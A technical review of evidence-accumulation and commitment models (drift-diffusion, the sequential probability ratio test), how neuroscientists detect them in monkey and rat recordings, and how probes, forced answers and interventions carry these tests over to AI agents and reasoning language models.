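# Detecting evidence integration and deliberation in sequential AI agents

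## What evidence accumulation and commitment mean, and which AI systems are studied

An AI agent that works through a task step by step may settle on its answer early or only at the last step, and the final output looks the same either way. Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals. For example, a monkey watches a noisy moving picture for about a second and then looks left or right. The eye movement shows what the monkey chose, but not how or when it decided.

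The standard account of what happens in that second is evidence accumulation (or evidence integration), in which the brain adds up successive pieces of noisy evidence and the animal acts once the total is large enough. AI researchers now apply the same account to artificial neural networks, often using the same terms. Some of these terms have changed meaning, so results from the two fields are easy to misread.

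### The drift-diffusion model

Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, illustrate evidence accumulation with a bag that holds a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws one coin and has to say which it is, after as many tosses as they like. They keep a running sum, in which each head adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182, favouring "trick", and each tail adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223, favouring "fair". For a 5% risk of error in each direction, they say "trick" when the sum reaches log 19, about 2.94, and "fair" when it reaches −2.94. A decision takes more than a hundred tosses on average, because each toss moves the sum by less than a tenth of the distance from zero to either threshold, and heads and tails largely cancel.

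The running sum is called the *decision variable*. At any moment, it shows which option the evidence favours and how strongly. The two stopping levels are called the *bounds*.

The drift-diffusion model is the same procedure with a continuous stream of evidence in place of tosses. The decision variable x starts at 0, and in each small interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the correct option comes in, and s dW is random noise of strength s. The process stops when x reaches +a (the correct choice, if v is positive) or −a (the wrong one). Two formulas follow, which Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give in slightly different notation:

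probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

When v = s = 1 and time is measured in seconds, a process with its bound at a = 1 ends at the correct choice 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Moving the bound to a = 2 raises accuracy to 98% but increases the average decision time to 1.93 seconds. This is the speed-accuracy trade-off, and here it comes entirely from the position of the bound, since the evidence is equally good in both cases.

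The coin procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s that needs fewer samples on average than any other test with the same error rates. The drift-diffusion model is the limit of that test as samples arrive faster and each carries less evidence, so it is optimal in the same sense.

An experimenter can also demand an answer at a fixed time instead of letting the decision-maker choose when to stop. Bogacz and colleagues call this interrogation, as opposed to free response, and the model answers according to the sign of x at that moment. If every trial ends at 0.76 seconds, again with v = s = 1, accuracy is 81%, seven points below what the bounded process achieves in the same average time. The bounded process is more accurate because it spends less time on trials where the evidence happens to be clear and more on the others.

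There are many variants. The primer in Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), *Knowing When to Move*, covers a starting point nearer to one bound (a bias), a bound that comes down as time passes (growing urgency), and a fixed allowance for seeing the stimulus and moving the hand or eye. Integration can also be imperfect. One version that Bogacz and colleagues analyse adds a term that depends on x itself:

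dx = (λx + v) dt + s dW

When λ is negative, the accumulated total decays and late evidence counts most, whereas a positive λ amplifies the total, so early evidence counts most. A bound alone can also make early evidence count most, because evidence that arrives after the process has stopped has no effect. So finding that early evidence weighs more in an animal or network doesn't by itself identify the mechanism.

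### Integration, deliberation and commitment

Gold and Shadlen define a decision as a deliberative process that ends in commitment, and by deliberation they mostly mean accumulating evidence. This definition works well enough for a monkey watching dots, where accumulation, deliberation and commitment happen together, but in AI systems they can happen separately.

Integration means combining successive pieces of evidence into one running quantity, x, that guides a choice. A system can integrate without ever committing. If it has a deadline but no bound, x keeps changing until someone asks for an answer. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wispinski, Stone and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of system usually mistaken for an integrator, which ignores weak samples and waits for a single one strong enough to act on. Like an integrator,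 it can be faster and more accurate on easy trials, so response times and error rates may not distinguish the two.

Deliberation, in the narrower sense that suits AI systems, is computation that compares or revises possible answers or plans after a system receives information and before it acts. It does not require new evidence. For example, a chess player looking at a position already has all the information and deliberates by comparing moves and their consequences. No noisy evidence arrives over time, so the player may deliberate without accumulating evidence.

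Commitment is the point after which new evidence no longer changes the choice. In the drift-diffusion model, this is the moment x reaches a bound. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, infer the moment of commitment from rats' neurons. They check the inferred moment by testing whether evidence affects the choice before it but not after it. Commitment applies to a single decision, so a second decision can still reverse the first.

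Favouring an option is much weaker than committing to it. Suppose v = s = a = 1 and the process has moved halfway to the wrong bound, so x = −0.5. It will still end at the correct bound 64% of the time, according to the error formula for arbitrary starting points in Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*. Researchers call it a *change of mind* when the favoured option switches like this before the final response.

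### Commitment and stabilisation

Many AI papers use "commitment" in a weaker sense. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment time as the first point, before the answer appears in the text, at which the model favours its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and keeps favouring it from then on. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), commitment begins where the answer is correct and stays correct at every later check. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, place the boundary at the sentence where the model's confidence rises most and treat it as the point where the answer stabilises.

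All of these describe a run as it actually happened. A better word for what they measure is *stabilisation*: the point after which the preferred answer stays the same in that run, whether or not new evidence could still have changed it. (There is a further use. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model "commits" in a sentence that settles on an answer choice in words, which is a fact about the text.)

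A juror may lean towards "guilty" from the second day of a trial and never waver, because every later witness supports the prosecution. Her opinion stabilised on day two, but whether she had committed by then depends on whether a solid alibi on day three would have changed her mind. We can't tell that from a record of the actual trial.

The drift-diffusion model defines the gap between stabilisation and commitment exactly. The favoured option stabilises when the accumulated evidence, x, crosses zero for the last time. Commitment always comes later, when x reaches the bound. Between these two moments, different evidence could have carried x back across zero. The time of stabilisation is therefore the earliest that commitment could have happened, and commitment may have come much later.

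Researchers often use stabilisation, the weaker measure, because they can compute it from existing runs. Testing for commitment requires new runs in which they change the evidence partway through and check whether the answer changes to match.

### The systems and their clocks

The drift-diffusion model measures time in seconds, but artificial networks have no such natural unit, so what counts as time depends on the system. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The list at a given layer and moment is called a *hidden state*.

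**Recurrent agents** carry a hidden state from one time step to the next, where they can keep a running total of evidence. Their time is measured in environment steps, each with one observation and one action. The agents that Wispinski and colleagues built for the moving-dots task can respond "left", "right" or "wait" at every step, so they choose when to answer, much as a monkey does. Some recurrent agents also run their layers several times before each action. These internal ticks give a second, finer measure of time, and the agent receives no new observation between them.

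**Game networks that choose in one pass** take a position in a game such as chess and output a move without searching through future positions. Their closest equivalent to time is depth, since layer 5 comes before layer 10. The first layer receives all the evidence. Such a network could still deliberate, but it can't trade speed for accuracy by taking longer on hard positions, because every position passes through the same number of layers.

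**Reasoning language models** write a *chain of thought*, which is text that comes before the answer. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per pass through its layers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Researchers measure time in tokens, or in sentences when they want fewer points to examine. The length of the reasoning varies from problem to problem, and the model ends it by writing a closing marker, so it has something like a stopping rule. It is less clear what counts as evidence, because the whole question is usually there from the start and the only new input is the model's own writing. This is one of the points where the comparison with animals is weaker.

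**Language-model agents with tools** search the web, run commands or edit files. Their clock is again the environment step, meaning one action and its result. But a single step can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, and each token requires a full pass through the layers. The answer to "when did the agent decide?" can therefore differ depending on whether time is counted in steps, tokens or layers. New evidence reaches these agents from outside, but their own actions determine much of it. An agent that already favours one explanation of a software bug tends to open files relevant to that explanation.

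### Probes, forced answers and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states from many runs, label each with, for example, the choice the agent later made, and fit the classifier to predict the label. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The sign of the sum gives the predicted choice and its size gives the strength of the prediction, so the sum can serve as a decoded decision variable. Neuroscientists do much the same with the firing rates of neurons.

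A *forced answer* is the answer a model gives when its chain of thought is cut short and it has to respond at once. The method is like the interrogation experiment, but the cutoff is measured in sentences instead of seconds. Scalena and colleagues split the chain into n sentences and cut it before the first sentence and after each one, which yields n + 1 answers. At each cut, they give the model the question, the sentences up to that point, a marker that closes the reasoning, and the opening words of a final answer to complete. They record each answer and its probability to trace how the answer forms.

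A forced answer shows what the model would say if stopped at that point, but the model may still change its answer if left to continue. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore distinguishes an answer the model can give on demand from one it has settled on. Letting the model continue from the cut can't replace forcing an answer. A model that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the rest of the original run from any cut, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so matching endings don't show when the model settled on its answer.

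In an *intervention*, the researcher changes a hidden state, a weight or a sentence of the written reasoning and checks whether the choice changes too. One common form, patching, copies a hidden state from one run into another.

Probe results need to be checked with interventions, because a hidden state can contain information that the network never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this disconnect between the probe and the original model among the main limitations of the method. It is a serious problem when a probe is used to determine when a network makes a decision. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, and the hard questions in the test set mostly have the answer "no". A probe could then accurately predict the network's answer from its earliest layers just by detecting difficulty, and so wrongly date the decision to a point before the network has computed anything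 that amounts to a choice.

According to *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a hidden state can also influence the output even when a probe recovers little from it, so a poor probe score at one layer doesn't show that the decision forms elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter. Testing such a hypothesis requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the choice changes too.

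## How neuroscientists detect accumulation and commitment in neural recordings

Much of the evidence for accumulation in the brain comes from a single task. A monkey watches a patch of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest flicker at random, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenter controls the difficulty by changing the percentage of dots that drift together, called the motion strength. At 50% the direction is obvious, and at 0% there is no right answer.

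Many of the recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps plan eye movements. Each LIP neuron responds to one region of the visual field, called its response field. The experimenter places one of the two targets there, so the neuron's firing reflects the developing decision for or against that target.

### A climb to a common level

Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, recorded 70 such neurons in two monkeys that could answer whenever they liked. For the first 200 milliseconds of motion, average firing did not depend on the motion. It then rose, and rose faster when the motion towards the neuron's target was stronger. By 75 milliseconds before an eye movement to that target, firing had reached about the same level regardless of the motion strength or how long the monkey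 had taken. This pattern, which Roitman and Shadlen had described in 2002, is what a decision variable rising to a bound should produce.

Hanks and colleagues also studied how monkeys decide when they hurry. In one condition, they rewarded correct answers immediately, which encouraged speed. In the other, they held the reward back until 600 to 800 milliseconds after the motion began, so a quick answer gained nothing. The monkeys behaved as if they had lowered the bound in the fast condition, where the drift-diffusion fits showed the decision variable travelling a 43% shorter distance before an answer. But firing just before the eye movement was the same in both conditions. In the fast condition, an extra signal unrelated to the motion raised firing earlier in the decision, which left less distance for the evidence to cover.

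Lowering the bound and raising everything beneath it are mathematically equivalent in the model, so the behaviour alone could not have told them apart. (The comparison is between two different sets of 35 neurons, because each condition ran for many days in a row.)

### Ramps, steps and averages

These curves are averages over many trials, so they can't show whether firing climbs gradually on any single trial. Suppose a neuron's activity starts each trial at 0 and jumps to 1 at a random time, uniformly distributed over the next second. After t seconds, a fraction t of the trials have jumped, so the average activity is t, which is a straight ramp even though activity doesn't ramp on any single trial. An accumulator that starts at 0 with a drift of 1 per second produces the same average.

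The two processes differ in how much the trials vary. At time t the jumping neuron is at 1 in a fraction t of the trials and at 0 in the rest, so the variance across trials is

t(1 − t)

This rises to 0.25 halfway through and falls back to zero by the end, when every trial has jumped. For an accumulator with noise of strength s and no bound, the variance is

s²t

which keeps growing. The two also differ in how well activity at one moment predicts activity later in the same trial. The correlation between times t₁ and t₂ (the later one) is

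accumulator: √(t₁ / t₂)

jumps: √(t₁(1 − t₂) / (t₂(1 − t₁)))

The correlation between values at 0.25 and 0.5 seconds is 0.71 for the accumulator and 0.58 for the jumps. Between values at 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, the correlation is still 0.58 for the jumps but rises to 0.82 for the accumulator, because more of the later total was already present at the earlier time.

This is hard to see in a real neuron because spikes are sparse and irregular. A neuron that fires 30 times a second produces an average of 0.75 spikes in a 25-millisecond window, and if the spikes are random (a Poisson process), 47% of such windows are empty. If the rate suddenly doubles, 22% are still empty, so one trial from one neuron provides too little data to show the jump by eye.

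Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, avoided this problem by fitting two statistical models to the spikes of 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In one model the firing rate drifted noisily towards a bound. In the other it jumped once, up or down, at a random moment. The fits used the spikes and the motion strength but not the monkeys' choices. The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better. It also predicted the variance across trials moderately well, while the ramping model predicted it worse than a constant would have. The direction of the inferred step predicted the monkey's choice better than the neuron's spike count did.

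Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) defended the ramping account in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*. Their most serious objection is that the stepping model allowed for random timing, while the ramping model required the ramp to start at a fixed time. The monkey had to watch the motion for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but its accuracy did not improve with viewing time, and Shadlen and colleagues estimate that it used between 70 and 310 milliseconds of the motion. It could therefore have begun integrating at a different moment on each trial, and a short ramp that began late would have counted in favour of steps.

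They also pointed to experiments that step models explain badly. When a monkey sees a sequence of shapes, each worth a known amount of evidence, LIP firing moves up or down a little with every shape. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) had found that this firing follows the summed log odds, the quantity in the coin example, up to a threshold. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should change the average firing less and less, because more neurons would already have jumped. According to Shadlen and colleagues, the effect of later shapes doesn't shrink in this way.

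In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016), Latimer and colleagues replied that other tasks and analyses did not bear on their finding that steps gave the better statistical description of most of these neurons. That is fair, but the finding is narrower than the claim that monkeys decide in steps. *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), by Pillow, Latimer and colleagues, later reported both stepping and ramping responses.

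Recording many neurons at once moved the dispute forward. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys and combined their activity into a weighted sum that could be followed through a single trial. They chose the weights in several ways, such as fitting a straight ramp to each trial or averaging the neurons whose response fields covered one target. The resulting traces looked much alike, and none looked like a ramp. They wandered up and down, their variance grew over time, and the correlations between pairs of moments varied much as the accumulator formula requires.

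Earlier values of a running total should also be redundant once a later value is known, since the total at 550 milliseconds already includes the evidence that had arrived by 400. Steinemann and colleagues tested this on trials where the monkey answered after at least 670 milliseconds. The signal at 400 milliseconds helped predict both the choice and the response time, but most of its predictive value disappeared once they accounted for the signal at 550 milliseconds.

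This doesn't prove that each neuron ramps. A hundred neurons that each jump at a different moment would also add up to something gradual, as Latimer and colleagues had pointed out themselves. But for the question of how a decision forms, the sum matters more than its parts, and in LIP the sum behaves like an accumulator. (Shadlen is an author of nearly all the LIP studies on the ramping side, so they are not fully independent of one another.)

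### Behaviour that looks like integration

Neural recordings can show how integration works only if the animal is integrating. In *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) simulated two strategies that don't integrate evidence. In the first, already mentioned, the decision-maker waits for a single sample strong enough to act on. They call this *extrema detection*. In the second, *snapshot*, the decision-maker looks at one sample at a random moment and answers based only on that. Under either strategy, the decision-maker guesses if the stimulus ends first.

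Both can pass the usual tests for integration. One test is the *integration kernel*, a curve that shows how much the evidence at each moment influenced the final choice. A perfect integrator has a flat kernel because it weights every moment equally. But snapshot also has a flat kernel if it samples the evidence at a uniformly random moment. Only one sample matters on each trial, but averaging over trials hides this, just as it hides the jumps of a stepping neuron.

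Extrema detection should favour early samples, since a later one matters only if no earlier one was strong enough to decide the trial. But the effect can be small. If a hard trial has 100 samples, each with a 0.2% chance of being strong enough, the last sample is 82% as likely to decide the trial as the first. Such trials also end in a guess 82% of the time, and Stine and colleagues found that the noise from guessing hides the slight decline in later samples' influence, even with tens of thousands of trials.

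Accuracy improves with viewing time under integration and under both rival strategies, so the improvement doesn't distinguish them. An integrator averages out more noise with more samples, while under the rival strategies a longer stimulus leaves fewer trials on which the decision-maker has to guess. When the decision-maker chooses when to answer, response times can at least identify the snapshot strategy. Under snapshot, response times don't lengthen on weak stimuli, because the timing of the look doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence.

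Stine and colleagues tested extrema detection against integration by comparing the sample quality and the non-decision time that each model requires. Extrema detection discards most of the evidence, so it needs much cleaner samples to reach the same accuracy. It also reaches decisions sooner, so more of the response time, typically 50 to 150 milliseconds more, must come from seeing the stimulus and moving the eyes. Six people did the dot task in two versions, one in which they answered when ready and one in which the experimenters set the viewing time. Each model had to explain both versions with the same sample quality. In separate trials with perfectly clear motion, the participants answered as fast as they could, which gave a direct measure of the non-decision time.

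Extrema detection failed at least one of these checks for every participant. Integration did very well for three of the six and less well for the others. Stine and colleagues concluded that all but one participant integrated evidence over a prolonged period. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, a later comparison of the same strategies, also supports integration.

The amount of data also matters. When Stine and colleagues simulated free-timing experiments with 10 trials at each stimulus strength, 181 of 200 data sets did not strongly support either model. With 1,000 trials at each strength, all but one clearly supported the model that had generated them.

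### Decoded changes of mind

When researchers decode a decision variable throughout a single trial, its sign sometimes changes, which suggests that the animal has changed its mind. The change may instead be a decoding error, because a value decoded from a limited number of neurons is noisy and will sometimes cross zero even if the animal's preference stays the same.

Kiani, Cueva and colleagues examined such crossings in 2014, in recordings from an area of monkeys' prefrontal cortex. The crossings fit the pattern expected of changes of mind if evidence is still coming in. They were more common early in a trial and when the motion was weak or moderate. They also led from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse, a bias that noise in the decoder should not produce.

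In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (2021), a computer decoded the decision variable from monkeys' motor cortex during each trial and used it to choose when the dots disappeared. The monkey then had to answer from whatever state it was in. This is like forcing an answer from a language model, except that the neural activity determined the timing. The decoded value predicted the choice much better than the stimulus did, and better than the average decoded value for that kind of trial, so the fluctuations within a trial were not just measurement noise. Robust changes of sign again had the statistics of changes of mind. The experimenters also added brief, weak pulses of motion, whose effects suggested that a decision ends when the variable reaches a bound, and that this bound shifts over time.

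Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, used behaviour to predict when rats changed their minds. Five rats heard clicks from the left and right, and the side with the faster clicking could switch at random during the trial, on average once a second. The rat had to report which side was faster when the trial ended, so it helped to forget old clicks. The researchers fitted a leaky accumulator to the choices alone and used it to predict the time of each change of mind. Activity in the frontal orienting fields, an area at the front of the rat's brain that helps to prepare turning movements, followed the predicted changes within 100 milliseconds. Because the model was fitted without neural data, this agreement is hard to attribute to a noisy decoder.

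How often an animal seems to waver also depends on which brain region researchers record. DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024), in *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, fitted accumulators to three regions of the rat brain, using 141 neurons from 11 animals. The frontal orienting fields gave too much weight to early clicks, while part of the striatum accumulated almost perfectly and changed sides more often. Neither region's accumulator matched the one that best described the rats' choices. A decision variable decoded from one region therefore reflects accumulation in that region, and the animal's choice may depend on several regions together.

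### What the decision is and when it ends

The sign of a decision variable doesn't show whether the decision is over. In the standard dot task, the monkey reports both its choice and the end of its decision with one eye movement, which makes the two hard to separate. When Steinemann and colleagues trained a decoder only to detect an upcoming eye movement, it predicted the monkey's choice almost as well as a decoder trained on the choices.

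Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, separated the report that a decision was finished from the report of the answer. Two monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had finished deciding, which made the dots vanish, and only later looked at one of two other targets to give their answer. In recordings of 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions, the weights that best predicted the end of the decision were unrelated to those that best predicted the answer. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was under 0.02 on average in both monkeys. Largely different neurons carried the two signals.

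The answer signal and the stopping signal were still part of the same decision. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, fluctuations in the answer signal increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the stopping signal. But a researcher who decoded only the answer could have done so accurately and missed the neurons that showed when the monkey had finished deciding.

### The moment of commitment in rats

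Luo and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to find the moment of commitment, in 12 rats. A rat holds its nose in a central port while clicks come from its left and right for between 0.2 and 1 second, at 40 clicks a second in total. It then turns to the side that played more. The easiest trials have an average ratio of 39 to 1 and the hardest 26 to 14. Because the rat has to keep its nose in the port for a fixed 1.5 seconds, its movement doesn't reveal when it decided.

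The clicks come at random moments with gaps between them, which makes it possible to separate two causes of changing neural activity: the latest click, and whatever the brain would have done without it. Luo and colleagues describe the state of the decision as a point z in a space of a few dimensions, which moves according to

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

where u is the click input. With no click, the movement is F(z, 0), the *autonomous* part. What a click adds is F(z, u) − F(z, 0), the *input-driven* part. The function F assigns an arrow to every point in the space, like a chart of ocean currents, and researchers call such a chart a flow field. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to find the flow field that best explained the spikes of all the neurons recorded together. It used only the spikes and the click times. The rats' choices played no part, and nothing in the method assumed a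 bound.

Two dimensions were enough for z to describe the recordings. Early in a trial, the clicks dominated and pushed z along one direction, while the brain's autonomous dynamics were weak. Later, the autonomous dynamics grew strong, the clicks had little effect, and z turned sharply onto a second direction, roughly at right angles to the first. Luo and colleagues saw this pattern across rats and sessions. They also fitted a restricted version of the network that could express only three earlier theories of the decision process, and it described the data less well. In all three theories, the autonomous dynamics matter from the start.

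This comparison requires a stimulus that changes over time. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* analyses an experiment in which monkeys judge whether a still checkerboard has more red or green squares. Luo and colleagues point out that the method used there recovers only the autonomous part of the dynamics. Studies of AI systems that receive the whole problem at once could have the same limitation.

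The switch from input-driven to autonomous movement resembles a drift-diffusion process reaching its bound. To date the switch on each trial, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model. A single decision variable z adds up clicks and noise until it reaches +B or −B, and then it stays there. Each neuron fires at a rate

h(w·z + b)

where b is the neuron's baseline and h is a function that keeps the rate positive. The weight w has one value while z is between the bounds and another once z has reached a bound, and every neuron switches at the same moment. This second weight is the only essential addition to the standard model.

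The model with separate weights before and after commitment explains much of the ramping and stepping. A neuron whose two weights are equal ramps up to the bound. A neuron with a much larger weight after commitment appears to step, and one with a larger weight before commitment ramps and then declines. In the sessions with reliable fits, 1,116 neurons had weights of similar size, 414 had clearly larger weights after commitment, and 1,529 had clearly larger weights before. A single process can therefore produce both kinds of neuron described in the LIP dispute, at least in the rat's frontal cortex and striatum.

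Luo and colleagues counted a rat as committed once the model's probability that z had reached a bound rose above 0.8. This happened in 34.7% of trials. The inferred commitment times varied widely, and some came a second or more before the rat moved. Choices alone would probably not have revealed these times. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues note that earlier fits to rats' choices put the bound effectively at infinity, which means the rat never commits.

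To check that these were moments of commitment, Luo and colleagues took the 9,397 of 55,057 trials that had at least 0.2 seconds of clicks on either side of the inferred moment. They aligned the trials to that moment and computed the integration kernel. The influence of the clicks dropped abruptly to zero. When they aligned the same kind of data to the start of the clicks, the kernel was a smooth curve with no abrupt drop.

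### Is the test circular?

A problem with this result is that the simple model assumes clicks after the bound have no effect, and it is fitted to spikes and choices together. The paper's discussion describes the inferred moment of commitment as based on the stimulus and the firing rates, but according to the methods, the estimate also uses the rat's choice on that trial.

Using an animal's choice to date its commitment can lead a researcher to find a commitment that the animal never made. In an extreme example, a rat hears five clicks and always picks the side with more. After two clicks on the right it is still listening, because three on the left would make it choose left. A researcher who knows every choice dates commitment to the first moment when the chosen side is two clicks ahead. Trials that begin right-right and end in a right choice therefore count as committed after the second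 click. The trial that goes right-right-left-left-left ends in a left choice, but the left is never two clicks ahead, so the researcher detects no commitment and excludes the trial. In all the remaining trials, the clicks after the supposed commitment don't change the choice, so the rat appears to have committed.

Luo and colleagues do much better than this because they have spikes. They show that the inferred moment is far more precise with neural data than with clicks and choices alone. But they don't discuss the circularity by name, and their most relevant checks address only part of it. As a control, they shuffled the inferred moments among trials, leaving the clicks and choices in place, which tests whether the drop depends on matching each moment to its own trial. But shuffling breaks the moment's link to the choice as well as to the spikes, so it would remove the drop whether the result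 was real or circular.

The flow fields are a stronger answer because they were estimated from spikes and clicks, without using choices, and already showed the clicks' influence weakening late in the decision. However, that is influence on neural activity, whereas the claim about commitment concerns choices. Together, the evidence makes a covert moment of commitment likely, but it is less certain than the kernel suggests that the clicks' influence falls sharply or reaches zero. A cleaner test would detect the moment of commitment from spikes alone during the trial and then play clicks favoring the other side.

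Rats were less accurate on trials without a detected moment of commitment, and these trials were more common when the evidence was weak. Both findings fit a decision that never reached a bound. But the 0.8 cutoff was a compromise between detecting commitment accurately and detecting it on more trials, so the rats may have committed on some of these trials without the model detecting it.

### Silencing the neurons

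A decision variable decoded from neurons, like one a probe decodes from an AI model, may play no part in the decision. To test whether it does, researchers silence the neurons and see whether the choices change.

Experiments that silenced LIP have produced conflicting results. Katz, Yates and colleagues reported in 2016 that silencing it with a drug left monkeys' performance on the dot task essentially intact. Silencing area MT, whose neurons respond to the motion itself, made the monkeys much worse. One interpretation was that LIP only receives a copy of a decision formed elsewhere. But in 2022, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and found that this biased their choices. The bias faded within a session, even though the neurons were still silent, and also over successive sessions, which suggests that other areas took over.

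If that is right, a null result may mean only that the researchers averaged over trials in which the brain had already compensated. It doesn't follow that accumulation happens in LIP, because a bias could also arise if LIP passes on a total that other areas compute. And since other areas can take over, LIP is not essential.

The rat experiments also tested when during a trial a brain area is needed. Luo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the click task depends on the frontal orienting fields and part of the striatum, and they confirmed with a drug that it also depends on another frontal area. But Boyd-Meredith and colleagues describe experiments in which brief disruption of the frontal orienting fields harmed choices only if it overlapped with the end of the clicks, even though neurons there tracked the evidence throughout. So this area seems to hold the currently favoured choice ready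 for action while accumulation happens elsewhere. Silencing it for the whole trial would not have revealed this role, only that the task depends on the area.

### Tests to carry over to AI agents

Five of these methods transfer to artificial networks. In some respects they work better there, because a researcher can record every unit, save the exact state of a run and restart from that state as often as needed.

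1. Follow the decision variable through single runs. An average over runs can turn sudden switches at different steps into a gradual build-up of confidence. The variance and the correlations between steps can tell these apart, as can the check that a later value makes earlier ones redundant.

2. Line runs up at the inferred moment of decision, since runs that switch at different steps will blur any sharp change. The rule that finds this moment should use neither the final answer nor any evidence that arrives later. Otherwise the result may be circular in the way the five-click example is.

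3. Change the evidence before and after that moment. An animal goes through each trial only once, so neuroscientists have to compare different trials that happen to have different clicks. With an artificial agent, a researcher can copy the state at one step and feed the copies opposite evidence. If the agent has committed, they should all end in the same choice, even when the new evidence is strong enough to have reversed it earlier.

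4. Simulate the rivals. Before concluding that an agent integrates, run the same analysis on artificial data from an agent that waits for one strong clue or looks only once. If the analysis finds integration there too, it can't support the conclusion.

5. Disturb the decision variable itself, at several different times, and check whether the choice follows. A null result needs a second look for compensation by other parts of the network, and an effect needs a check that the disturbance did not simply damage the agent's ability to act.

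## Agents trained on the decision tasks given to animals

The most direct way to apply these tests to an artificial agent is to train it on a task given to animals. The stimulus, the analysis and the expected result then come from neuroscience, so researchers can compare almost every measurement of the agent with the same measurement from a monkey or a mouse.

### A network that watches moving dots

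Wispinski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on the moving-dots task, which is also given to animals. In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. This network saw no examples of animal decisions, and nothing in its design required it to add up evidence.

The network's input is a video of seven dots in an image of 55 by 55 pixels, and at each step it receives the latest four frames. A convolutional layer applies the same 64 small filters across the whole image and sums each filter's output, which gives 64 numbers describing the motion at that moment. These numbers feed a layer of 128 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which can each keep, erase or update a stored value from one step to the next. Only this layer can hold evidence older than four frames. It feeds two outputs, the *actor*, which chooses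 between "left", "right" and "wait", and the *critic*, which predicts future reward. Training uses the critic's prediction to determine whether an action turned out better than expected.

A correct answer while the dots are moving earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0. An answer before the dots appear or after they vanish costs 0.1. Waiting has no direct cost. The agent hurries only because of the discount rate, γ, a number no greater than 1 by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay. One more step is therefore worth waiting for if

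γ × (accuracy after the next step) > accuracy now

To find out how much accuracy each step can add, Wispinski and colleagues hand-built an accumulator with perfect knowledge of how the dots move. Averaged over all motion strengths, it was right 80.3% of the time after one sample of motion, 86.2% after two and 89.1% after three. At γ = 0.99, both extra samples are worth waiting for. At γ = 0.96, only the second is (0.96 × 86.2 = 82.8, more than 80.3, but 0.96 × 89.1 = 85.5, less than 86.2).

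As this rule suggests, agents with a higher discount rate, γ, were slower and more accurate. Across agents, γ ranged from 0.96 to 1, according to Wispinski's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Adaptive decision making in dynamic environments by artificial and biological agents*, which contains an earlier version of the study. All the agents were faster and more accurate when the motion was strong. Training fixes each agent's trade-off between speed and accuracy, whereas Hanks and colleagues' monkeys changed theirs when the rewards changed.

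### Does the network accumulate?

The main group of agents reached 93.3% accuracy, far above the 80.3% that one sample allows. This doesn't show that the agents used several samples, although Wispinski and colleagues take it as a sign that they did. As a control, they trained nine agents with an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM, so these agents could not store a running total. The control agents still beat 80.3%, with much the same pattern of choices and response times as the main group, and they learned the task faster.

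This is possible because the 80.3% limit applies to a sample taken at a fixed time, while an extrema detector waits for an extreme sample. Suppose each sample is the true signal, 0.85, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that its sign is correct 80% of the time. An agent that waits for a sample above 2 or below −2 will be right 98% of the time. It needs about eight samples on average and never adds them together.

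So the case for accumulation rests on activity inside the network. About 75% of the convolutional units followed the strength and direction of the current motion, as neurons in area MT do. In the LSTM layer, 72.9% of units showed a build-up of activity whose slope depended on motion strength, as in LIP. The 72.9% figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wispinski and colleagues measured the slope only from the moment the dots appeared to the first full step of motion. By then the network had received only one sample, so a unit that just passed on the latest sample would also count as building up.

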